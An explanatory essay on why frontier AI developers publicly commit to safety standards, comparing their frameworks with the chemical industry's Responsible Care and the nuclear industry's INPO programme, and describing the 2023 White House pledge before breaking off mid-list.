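# Why AI companies publicly commit to safety standards, and how their motives shape the standards

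## What a public safety commitment is and why a company might make one

In AI safety, a public commitment is a company's announcement that it will follow a safety standard, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A safety standard is a written set of rules for how a company tests, protects and releases its AI systems, and it may belong to one company or be shared by several. The best-known examples come from frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within a few months. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a shared document that six American companies signed in September 2026.

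No law required companies to make these promises. Keeping them takes money and staff time, and sometimes means releasing a product late in an industry where many companies believe that being first is very valuable. Companies' reasons for making the promises affect what the promises are worth, because a company that wants to reassure its customers would sensibly write different rules from one that wants to prevent legislation.

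### Trigger and obligation

A rule in a safety standard has a trigger, which is the condition that brings the rule into force, and an obligation, which is what the company must then do. In an example from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), the trigger is an AI model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and he suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent. The company may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting the advice. It may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely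 to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should neither release the model nor store it.

An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard once a model reaches a stated capability. It appeals partly because people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can agree to the same rule, since the sceptics think it will require little of them beyond some testing. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. It usually consists largely of if-then commitments.

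Other standards apply whether or not a model has become dangerous. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

### Writing a policy, announcing it, joining one

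A company can keep its safety standard private. Managers can then grant exceptions, and later management can delete the standard without explaining why to outsiders. Announcing the standard is a separate act, as is joining one that other companies or a government helped to write. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes a path from internal policy to shared pledge to law, with aviation as the precedent: airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations, and those practices became the foundation of formal American rules. Companies do not always follow that order. By 2024, sixteen had announced that they would write frontier safety frameworks, when Karnofsky could point to only three industry leaders with relatively detailed ones.

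Announcing a safety rule gives a company more to lose by going back on it. The announcement doesn't directly improve the safeguards, since a server can be guarded just as well in secret.

A public safety commitment also carries legal risk. The law firm Kelley Drye argues in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can enforce pledges that companies made at the White House in 2023. The FTC's power rests on a ban on deception. *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a July 2026 note by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that a company deceives when it states, omits or does something material that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency has also warned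 companies selling access to AI models that they must keep their commitments to customers, wherever they made them. That warning was about privacy, and it is much less clear whether it would apply to a loosely worded safety pledge. Kelley Drye concedes that verbs like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave the companies wiggle room.

A company that breaks a public safety commitment also faces embarrassment. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when he and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the idea of such policies in 2023, they needed companies to dislike falling short of a standard they had publicly tied to safe development, but they didn't need the promises to be ironclad. The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) are stricter in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. They model companies that cut pollution voluntarily before campaigners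 decide whether to lobby for a law, and they assume that the companies cannot undo the cut. Without that assumption, they note, the cut has no commitment value and no strategic effect. Their examples of a binding promise are clean equipment built into the factory, a legal right sold to an environmental group, and a brand tied irrevocably to the promise through advertising.

Of the three kinds of binding, a frontier safety framework most resembles advertising and has little in common with factory equipment, because the company that wrote it can rewrite it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts unilateral revision among the main weaknesses of such commitments, along with the lack of any forum where companies must justify their safety decisions. An announcement therefore binds the company roughly in proportion to the reputational damage and legal trouble it would face for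 retreating, which vary by company and from year to year.

### The motives and how each would work

Reputation is the obvious motive. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, starts from the standard economic account that buyers who prefer safe products will punish a company for unsafe ones if they can tell the difference. Few customers can judge how a complex AI model might fail, so they may have to rely on a company's visible promise instead, and a promise that requires little of the company may reassure them nearly as well as one that requires a lot. One company's conduct can also affect the reputation of others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) observes that a whole industry often suffers from a failure to self-regulate. Careful companies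 therefore have a reason to draw the others into a joint standard, though every company is also tempted to benefit from the industry's good name without helping to earn it.

A safety commitment can help a company defend itself against negligence claims, which depend on whether it took reasonable care. Wildeford explains that judges often look at what similar companies do, so a practice that begins as a voluntary commitment can become the standard for every company. A company that follows the common practice can point to it if sued. Maxwell and colleagues also cite an observation from environmental law that courts are often more lenient with offenders that have their own audit and compliance programmes. But if a company breaks a published promise, the other side's lawyers can use the promise against it.

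Customers, investors and staff can each demand a safety standard. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, lists where this demand could arise: the purchasing rules of governments and companies, investors' checks before a large investment or loan, insurers' criteria, and consumers who read independent scorecards. Consumers are probably the weakest of these. The political economist Neil Malhotra remarked that, on some evidence, they watch prices and care little about corporate responsibility (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2019). A corporate buyer who must justify a purchase to a risk department has more reason to care, and investors may infer something about a company from a promise that a careless rival would lose too much by making. Google announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon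 programme.

Bringing competitors along is a motive peculiar to races. Askell and colleagues describe the mechanism. Suppose each company values first place above second and second above third. If one of them cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others cut too. They all finish roughly where they would have finished anyway, with more dangerous products. A company caught in this position may gain from a promise if rivals answer it with promises of their own, which is the logic of a two-company game in which each prefers caution only when the other is cautious. Anthropic calls the hope a "race to the top": one company's stricter policy leads others to match it. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make such cooperation likelier:

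- high trust between the companies;
- large shared gains if all cooperate;
- small losses for a company that cooperates alone;
- small gains for a company that cheats;
- large shared losses if all cheat.

Two of these reasons affect how a company drafts its commitment. Outside checks build trust, and an exit clause limits a company's losses if no other company keeps a similar commitment.

Expected regulation can give a company three different motives for adopting a voluntary standard, and people often confuse them. The company may want to prepare by learning to comply before it must. It may want to shape the law. Karnofsky argued in 2026 that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody yet does, and he had hoped from the start that voluntary practice would become a floor for regulation. Or it may want to forestall regulation by making a law less likely,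 later or milder. Maxwell and colleagues quote Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American home appliance makers' association, as saying that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." In their model, companies do this by volunteering just enough that campaigners no longer find it worthwhile to fight for regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz argue in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that modest private rules can head off stricter public ones, and they tested the idea in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Such experiments can measure how an audience reacts to a voluntary rule, but not whether a particular company adopted one to forestall regulation.

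Raising rivals' costs is the least discussed motive and the most cynical. A company that already pays for a safeguard gains if a rule forces others to pay for it too. Maxwell and colleagues dismiss the possibility in a footnote because their model assumes identical companies and no newcomers. Neither assumption fits AI, since frontier developers differ a good deal in money and staff, and Karnofsky expected in 2024 that falling costs would keep bringing in new players. The motive is therefore worth listing, though this isn't evidence that any company acts on it.

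A company might also commit to a standard because its leaders think the standard reduces danger. Askell and colleagues assume as a worst case that companies care only about profit, though they find this implausible. They also warn that treating companies as profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

A company may also make a public commitment to bind its own organisation, because its leaders' conviction is not enough to get a safeguard built. Anthropic lists an "internal forcing function" first among the aims of its policy. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, says that blocking weapons advice required work from many people. Engineers had to fit filters into live products, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and partners who sold the models elsewhere had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities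 and their own views on what was dangerous, but they shared a common instruction because the company had publicly declared the goal. He doubts that Anthropic would have got as far without something very much like the policy, though he is uncertain whether the result was worth all the effort.

### Features that differ from one standard to the next

If companies' motives shape a safety standard, the effects should appear in seven of its features. One is scope, meaning which companies, models and dangers the rules apply to. For instance, a rule about released products may leave out models that a company uses only internally. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recommends that future commitments target the specific roles of companies. This is sensible because a chipmaker and a model developer can hardly keep the same promise.

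A company needs a test to tell whether a model has reached the trigger, and these tests vary widely. In the weapons example, Karnofsky's ideal test would have novices try to make a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run that trial. The usual substitute is a set of chemistry or biology questions. A poor score suggests that the model is far from dangerous, but a good score doesn't show that it is dangerous, so the conclusion depends as much on who interprets the score as on the score itself.

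Strictness is how much a company must do once the trigger is met, and it can differ widely between commitments with similar triggers. According to Karnofsky, OpenAI and Anthropic's 2024 frameworks tied specific safeguards to specific capability levels, while Google DeepMind's named comparable levels but let the company choose safeguards case by case.

Disclosure is what the company publishes about its tests, safeguards and failures. In Brundage's account, outside checking ranges from an assessor who uses the same product as any customer to an auditor who reads internal documents and training data.

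An exit clause states when a company may stop complying with its commitments. Karnofsky's 2024 sample wording would free a company from its commitments if someone who ignores them is close to building more capable models. This is a competitor clause, which lets a company change its safeguards according to what rivals do. A unilateral commitment is one the company keeps whatever its competitors do. In its policy, Anthropic now lists what it expects to achieve regardless of other companies separately from recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

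Finally, the penalty is what happens to a company that fails to meet its commitment. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", which leaves open what would happen to a signatory that ignored it.

### What each motive predicts

A company with only one motive would write a standard to suit that motive. The table lists what to expect for each motive and what would count against that guess.

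| If a company mainly wants to… | expect… | and be surprised by… |
|---|---|---|
| protect its reputation | visible promises that cost little | expensive safeguards that outsiders never see |
| defend itself in court | documented procedures, good records, hedged verbs | firm promises about outcomes |
| satisfy customers and investors | certificates and audit reports that a buyer can file | rules without any outside checking |
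| satisfy its staff | limits on the uses that staff object to | silence on those uses |
| bring competitors along | general rules that are easy to copy | rules that depend on the company's own secret methods |
| prepare for or shape regulation | the wording of draft laws, or wording fit for one | opposition to a law that copies its own standard |
| forestall regulation | modest rules, many signatories, an announcement while lawmakers are deciding | support for a law stricter than the standard |
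| raise rivals' costs | rules it already meets and others cannot meet cheaply, with calls to make them compulsory | free gifts of the tools needed to comply |
| reduce danger | strict duties aimed at the worst harms, including in internal use | tests that no model is ever likely to fail |
| bind its own organisation | specific targets, dates and responsible officers | goals that any manager can reinterpret |

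These are predictions, and the record may contradict them. Some also conflict with each other. A lawyer preparing for court would remove the firm dates that a manager wants for discipline, so several people with different concerns may have written a document that has precise thresholds in one chapter and "we will strive to" in the next.

### Why motive is hard to infer

Companies give flattering reasons for their safety commitments, and few executives are as frank as Phillips was about household appliances. Anthropic's account of its 2023 policy lists four aims: disciplining itself, encouraging other companies, building consensus about risk, and working with governments later on. All four may be sincere, but the list omits sales, recruitment and lawsuits, which a press release would be unlikely to mention.

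Readers often can't determine a company's motive from the text of its commitment either. Karnofsky's weapons rule could have been written by someone who believes in the danger, a recruiter who wants to attract worried researchers, or a lobbyist who wants Congress to think the problem is under control. A company preparing for a law and a company trying to prevent one can publish the same standard, word for word. They would differ in what their lobbyists ask for, which isn't in the standard.

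People within a company can also understand its commitment differently. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic writes that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company "to a mast" and was an explicit commitment he should hold it to. Karnofsky answers that in his own writing, such policies always worked through government action, and that he generally discussed escape clauses. The critic accepts that Karnofsky had been consistent with him, but says other employees had not talked that way. They could both be right, in which case there is no single answer to what "Anthropic" meant by its promise. Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, since he is married to Anthropic's president and in 2024 disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

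What companies do is better evidence of their motives than what they say, and the timing of a commitment is part of that evidence. Google made its weapons pledge after the staff protests, which suggests that it was concerned about its staff and reputation. Wildeford counted new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the Paris summit of February 2025, the deadline that companies had accepted the year before. This cluster shows that government attention leads companies to write frameworks, but not what the companies hoped to gain. Refusals are also informative, because a company loses goodwill by refusing. If it declines to sign, or signs only after a clause is removed, it shows which clause it expects to be harmed by.

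Revisions to a commitment can also be evidence of why a company made it. Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape, after it had dismissed employees who protested against a contract with Israel. If Google made the pledge because of staff pressure, dropping it is consistent with the company fearing its staff less than before.

Abandoning a safety commitment doesn't by itself show that a company was insincere. Karnofsky predicts that a company which committed only to look good will abandon the commitment when it would clearly constrain what the company does. But he also defends Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its implied promise to pause unilaterally as the choice of people who care about risk. It is more useful to ask what the company had already given up to keep its promise, whether it announced the change before it needed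 to be released from the promise, and what it put in place of the old rule.

Some retreats from a commitment never become public. Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because the declaration could have forced a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, reports this incentive as one of the justifications for changing the policy. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" of this kind, but maintains that the company made no unreasonable calls. A company under such pressure can escape the obligation without changing its standard by deciding that the test results fall just short of the threshold, and outsiders could catch this only if they saw the results.

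## Chemical and nuclear industry programmes: what earlier voluntary standards achieved

Outsiders could see the results of a voluntary standard in the American chemical industry, where plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. The industry's main trade association adopted the standard, called Responsible Care, in 1989, so researchers could compare companies that committed to it with companies that didn't. American nuclear utilities had founded a much tougher programme in 1979, with inspectors, grades and an insurer that reads the inspectors' reports. Each industry acted after a disaster at one company made people afraid of the whole industry.

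### Why rivals acted together

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. American chemical companies with no connection to the plant soon had trouble buying insurance. Public opinion of the industry was already worsening. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

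A careful company can't repair that kind of reputation alone. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled learning from Bhopal that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt." Barnett and King measured this effect in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008). They tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 industrial accidents that injured or killed someone between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent on average. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1 percent, and afterwards it was negligible.

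The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them, covering areas such as emergency response, plant safety, pollution and how customers handled products. The codes covered what a company should do and whom it should employ, but set no pollution targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for instance, but chose how much to reduce it and how. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper.

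Each member graded its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a simple total in pounds would have counted food colouring the same as chlorine gas. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. This adjustment was needed because members owned the bigger plants and worked in the more polluting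 branches.

Companies that polluted more than the norm for their branch of the industry were more likely to join. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test, which in effect compares each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference was no longer statistically significant in that test, but few companies switched, so there was little data to detect one. They are therefore cautious about saying that membership made companies worse, and more confident that it did not make them better.

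From 1990 the yearly rate at which companies outside Responsible Care cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by about 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Members could therefore have truthfully advertised that their pollution was falling, but this would not have been evidence that Responsible Care was the cause.

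In a later and more critical study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

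Any such study is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If the ones with the hardest pollution problems sign up, the programme will look bad even if it helps. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for pressures that would push a company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study. For example, if neighbours or local officials press Dow over a plant in New Jersey, Dow may find Responsible Care more attractive. If it joins, all its plants enter the programme, but the pressure in New Jersey gives it no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. The method assumes that engineers in Louisiana learn nothing useful from the clean-up in New Jersey. That assumption is open to doubt, although the statistical checks did not reject it.

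The 15.9 percent figure also deserves some caution because an earlier draft of the same study, with 2,735 plants, estimated the average effect on pollution per employee at between a 2 percent decrease and a 12 percent increase, a range that includes no effect. The claim that Responsible Care made pollution worse thus depends a good deal on the sample and the model. Neither version of the study, nor King and Lenox's work, found that the programme made the average member cleaner.

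The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69 percent reduction. When members were instead matched with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents. Members may have worked hardest on preventing accidents because these threatened their shared reputation. An explosion makes the news and hurts every company's share price, while a few extra tons of routine emissions are recorded in a government database.

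### How free riders could produce these results

A company could join Responsible Care and benefit from the industry's reputation without helping to earn it. It could sign the codes, file a favourable self-assessment and change very little. King and Lenox describe membership as a form of insurance, since a member accused of environmental damage could answer that it had followed accepted practice. This defence is most useful to a company with a poor record, which would explain why dirtier companies joined more often.

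A company could also free-ride by staying out. Barnett and King found that the softer market reaction after 1989 applied to accidents at member companies and protected the share prices of members and non-members equally, so non-members benefited without paying dues. Large, well-known companies still had reason to join, because they had so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that they gained from joining even if others did nothing.

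The association had few ways to punish free riders, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. It relied instead on embarrassment in meetings, shared advice and the hope that good habits would spread. King and Lenox tested whether these informal pressures could replace penalties, and concluded that they had not been enough. They also mention a more favourable interpretation of their data, which is that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it, whose emissions then fell faster.

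The programme's design suggests that the companies were more concerned about their reputation than about pollution. The first code dealt with community outreach, members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. Still, the accident study suggests that the programme was more than publicity, because companies that cared only about appearances probably wouldn't have cut their accidents.

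### Adding outside auditors

The association reformed the programme after the critical research appeared. When Lenox presented further findings in 2002, the association's spokesman replied that a modern management system had already replaced the old codes (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped the programme (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

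The new rules, described in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), required every member from 2005 to hire an accredited auditing firm to examine its headquarters and some of its plants. The first round was due by the end of 2007, with a renewal every three years. The auditors checked whether the company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and following them up, but not whether its emissions were below any particular level.

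Two studies tested the change by comparing members' plants with non-members' plants before and after 2005. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

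Outside auditors may still be useful. The auditors in this programme were certifying paperwork and procedures, and a company can have an excellent procedure for pursuing an easy goal. If members already had fewer accidents, as Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate, auditors also had fewer left to prevent. By 2002 the law covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things.

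The American Chemistry Council advertises that in 2024 its members' worker safety record was more than four times better than the average for American manufacturing. That may well be right, but the figure compares chemical companies with factories of every kind, so it is weak evidence of what Responsible Care or its auditors contributed.

### Promising just enough to avoid a law

Companies also had regulation in mind when they adopted Responsible Care. Vidovic and colleagues list the expectation of stricter regulation among the programme's origins, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft cites a researcher who read the association's confidential papers and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If that was the aim, the programme either failed or only delayed regulation, since much of it was law by 2002, though no one can know what laws Congress would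 have passed without it.

In the model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, companies clean up just enough that campaigners no longer bother to fight for a law. This can work because organising takes money and effort whatever the outcome. If campaigners do organise, the strength of the law depends on how hard each side lobbies.

The companies aim to do enough voluntarily that campaigning for a law is no longer worthwhile. In a simplified version, campaigners value a law at 50 and would have to spend 15 to win it. If companies deliver 36 of that benefit themselves, the law would add only 14, which is less than the campaign would cost. The campaigners are slightly better off, since they get 36 without spending anything and would have netted 35 from winning the law. People who would have benefited from the law without paying for the campaign are worse off than if it had passed. Companies can offer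 less when campaigners find it harder to organise.

In the version of their paper published in 2000, the three economists tested the idea on toxic releases in American states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies cut their releases more where membership was higher, as the model predicts. But people who join such groups also complain to plant managers, write to newspapers and vote, which could explain the cuts too. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel cite the work, alongside a study of voting rates, as evidence that local politics affect pollution, which is a broader claim than saying companies cut pollution to forestall regulation.

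Companies can seldom be sure of stopping a law, so it helps to put the choice in terms of chances. Suppose that a law would cost an industry 100 and has a 60 percent chance of passing. Its expected cost is 60. A pledge costs 20 and cuts the chance to 30 percent. The industry now pays 20 for certain and expects to lose another 30 to the law, which makes 50. The pledge therefore saves 10, and it would pay at any cost below 30:

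| | Cost of pledge | Chance of law | Expected cost of law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Pledge | 20 | 30% | 30 | 50 |

This calculation doesn't depend on how much danger the pledge removes, so the industry would prefer a pledge costing 10 if it calmed legislators just as well. The total would be lower if the pledged work also counted towards obeying the law. In the best case, all 20 would count, the law would cost only another 80, and the total would fall to 44.

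The arithmetic also gives each company a reason to free-ride. If the industry consists of ten equal companies, the law would cost each of them 10 and the pledge 2. If all ten sign, each expects to lose 5 in total, against 6 without a pledge. But if one stays out and the chance of a law rises only from 30 to 33 percent, that company expects to lose 3.3. Every company has the same incentive to stay out, and if they all do, there is no pledge.

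### The nuclear industry's inspectors

A federal regulator already licensed and inspected American nuclear utilities, so they could not hope to forestall regulation. In 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's founding chairman later explained that an event at any plant would affect every plant: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history, Joseph Rees judged the programme a surprising success.

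INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how the institute evaluated plants at the time. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visited each plant. Some members came from other utilities, which lent INPO more than 600 staff for short assignments in 2006. The team watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator, examined maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and training, and looked for signs that managers were putting safety second. It then met the utility's chief executive and graded the plant from 1, for excellent, to 5, for a plant whose safety margin had shrunk substantially. The utility had to commit to specific corrections, and the next team checked them.

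INPO's grade put personal pressure on chief executives. The grade was private, but twelve chief executives sat on INPO's board in 2007, so an executive whose plant did badly had to answer to an organisation that his peers ran. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one utility executive told Claims Journal (2010).

INPO also had stronger measures for a utility that ignored it. INPO's chief executive could bypass the utility's management and go to its board of directors, and as a last resort could suspend the utility's membership. INPO reported in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend a member. A suspended utility would have struggled to get insurance, and the utilities had authorised their joint insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to read INPO's evaluations. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, has listed insurance rates, the grades and pressure from the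 rest of the industry among the things that kept utilities accountable.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a reactor down, stood behind INPO's programme. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and closed it. INPO normally kept its findings confidential, so a utility could admit a fault without immediate press coverage, but it knew that resisting INPO might bring in the NRC.

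According to INPO's own figures, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and its safety systems shut the reactor down automatically six times a year. By 2007 it produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accidents had each fallen by a factor of seven. But every utility joined INPO at once, so there are no non-members to compare, and stricter federal rules, better equipment and experience would also have improved the results. The case for INPO therefore rests on Rees's history and the programme's design. It lacks a comparison group like the one behind the case against Responsible Care, which draws on thousands of plants.

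INPO also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO blamed a poor safety culture at the plant and had every American plant study the event. The nuclear critic David Lochbaum (2008) argued that if INPO's enforcement worked, a plant's decline would be corrected before it fell below the NRC's legal minimum, because it would have fallen below INPO's higher standards first.

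Even so, INPO is hard to explain as public relations, because a utility gets no good press from a secret grade. Utilities did have a commercial reason to cooperate beyond survival, because a plant that rarely breaks down sells more electricity. INPO still describes its work in commercial terms. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that INPO is eager to show how its focus on safety and reliability has helped utilities take advantage of new growth opportunities.

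INPO also stays out of lobbying, which it says would undermine its credibility. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that safety standards can suffer when the body that writes them also lobbies. The American Petroleum Institute wrote the oil industry's safety standards while also being its main lobbyist, and industry officials told the commission that its standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. Federal regulators then copied those standards into their own rules. The founders of any new standards body, including the proposed one for AI, have to decide whether it will also lobby for the industry in Washington.

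### How far AI resembles either industry

The oil spill commission asked whether drillers could copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* summarises three similarities the commission saw between the drilling and nuclear industries: the worst company can ruin the reputation of all, the companies know far more about their technology than any government body could, and none can operate without government permission.

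The first two similarities hold fairly well for AI. If one company's model helped someone commit a massacre, legislators would probably regulate its competitors too, and few outsiders understand frontier models as well as the people who train them. The third does not hold, because American frontier developers have no equivalent of a reactor licence for a regulator to suspend. An AI version of INPO would therefore have no such threat to back up its standards unless Congress created one.

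Frontier AI developers also compete more directly than nuclear utilities did. King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between utilities, so a utility lost little by teaching another how to run a reactor. Frontier developers sell to the same customers and are trying to overtake one another. One of them may willingly share a way of blocking weapons advice but be more reluctant to let a rival's engineers spend two weeks inside its laboratory. The nuclear industry was also small and stable, with 26 utilities on 66 sites, and its reactors could not be copied and run abroad as AI models can.

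In these respects AI looks more like chemicals, where competitors promised to improve, chose their own targets and graded themselves. But the chemical industry had a public register of emissions, and without it nobody could have shown that members of the programme did no better than outsiders. King and Lenox remark that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable record of how often each company's safeguards fail. Researchers also cannot count the harms that matter most in a frontier safety framework as they counted tons of toxic waste, because those harms should never happen even once.

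Chemical companies and nuclear utilities organised after Bhopal and Three Mile Island, when each could see how another company's accident would hurt it. Frontier developers began writing their standards before any disaster of that size. They deserve credit for starting early, but they may have less reason to police one another as a result. Before Bhopal, a chemical company's shares fell only 0.3 percent when a competitor had an accident, and no American chemical company had yet made commitments under Responsible Care.

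## The White House pledge of 2023 and the Seoul pledge of 2024

The first safety standard shared by several frontier developers began with a government request, unlike the chemical and nuclear programmes, which each began after an accident. On 21 July 2023, seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) announced at President Joe Biden's White House that they would follow eight commitments on AI safety. Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frontier safety frameworks. Neither pledge provided for inspections or penalties.

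### What each side wanted in 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, while Congress was debating AI laws. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the administration wanted to be seen acting in the meantime. A pledge suited that purpose because it needed no vote in Congress. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes Biden as saying that the seven companies had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe. The White House fact sheet *Biden Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* also promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation, so Biden wasn't presenting the companies' promises as a replacement for law.

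The government also worried about theft. According to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, the head of the National Security Agency and the American ambassador for cyberspace had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. Federal officials had already briefed the companies on cybersecurity.

What the companies wanted is harder to establish, because most of the public statements came from the White House. In the commitments themselves, the signatories stated that testing their models for dangers was essential for building successful products, for public confidence and for guarding against threats to national security. They openly listed the commercial reason first, though the order proves little about their motives.

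Companies may also have wanted permission to cooperate. Antitrust law had limited what the chemical association could do to its members. Researchers had worried that the same law might stop AI companies from working together on safety, and Ee and O'Brien suggest that the White House's endorsement could ease that fear. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

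Eight more companies signed the White House commitments in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its own AI product. Some of the later signatories build few models of their own, so a promise to guard their most powerful unreleased model required little of them.

### The eight commitments and their wording

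In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies agreed to:

1. have employees and outsiders try to make their models do dangerous things, a practice known as red-teaming;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by offering prizes;
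5. help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
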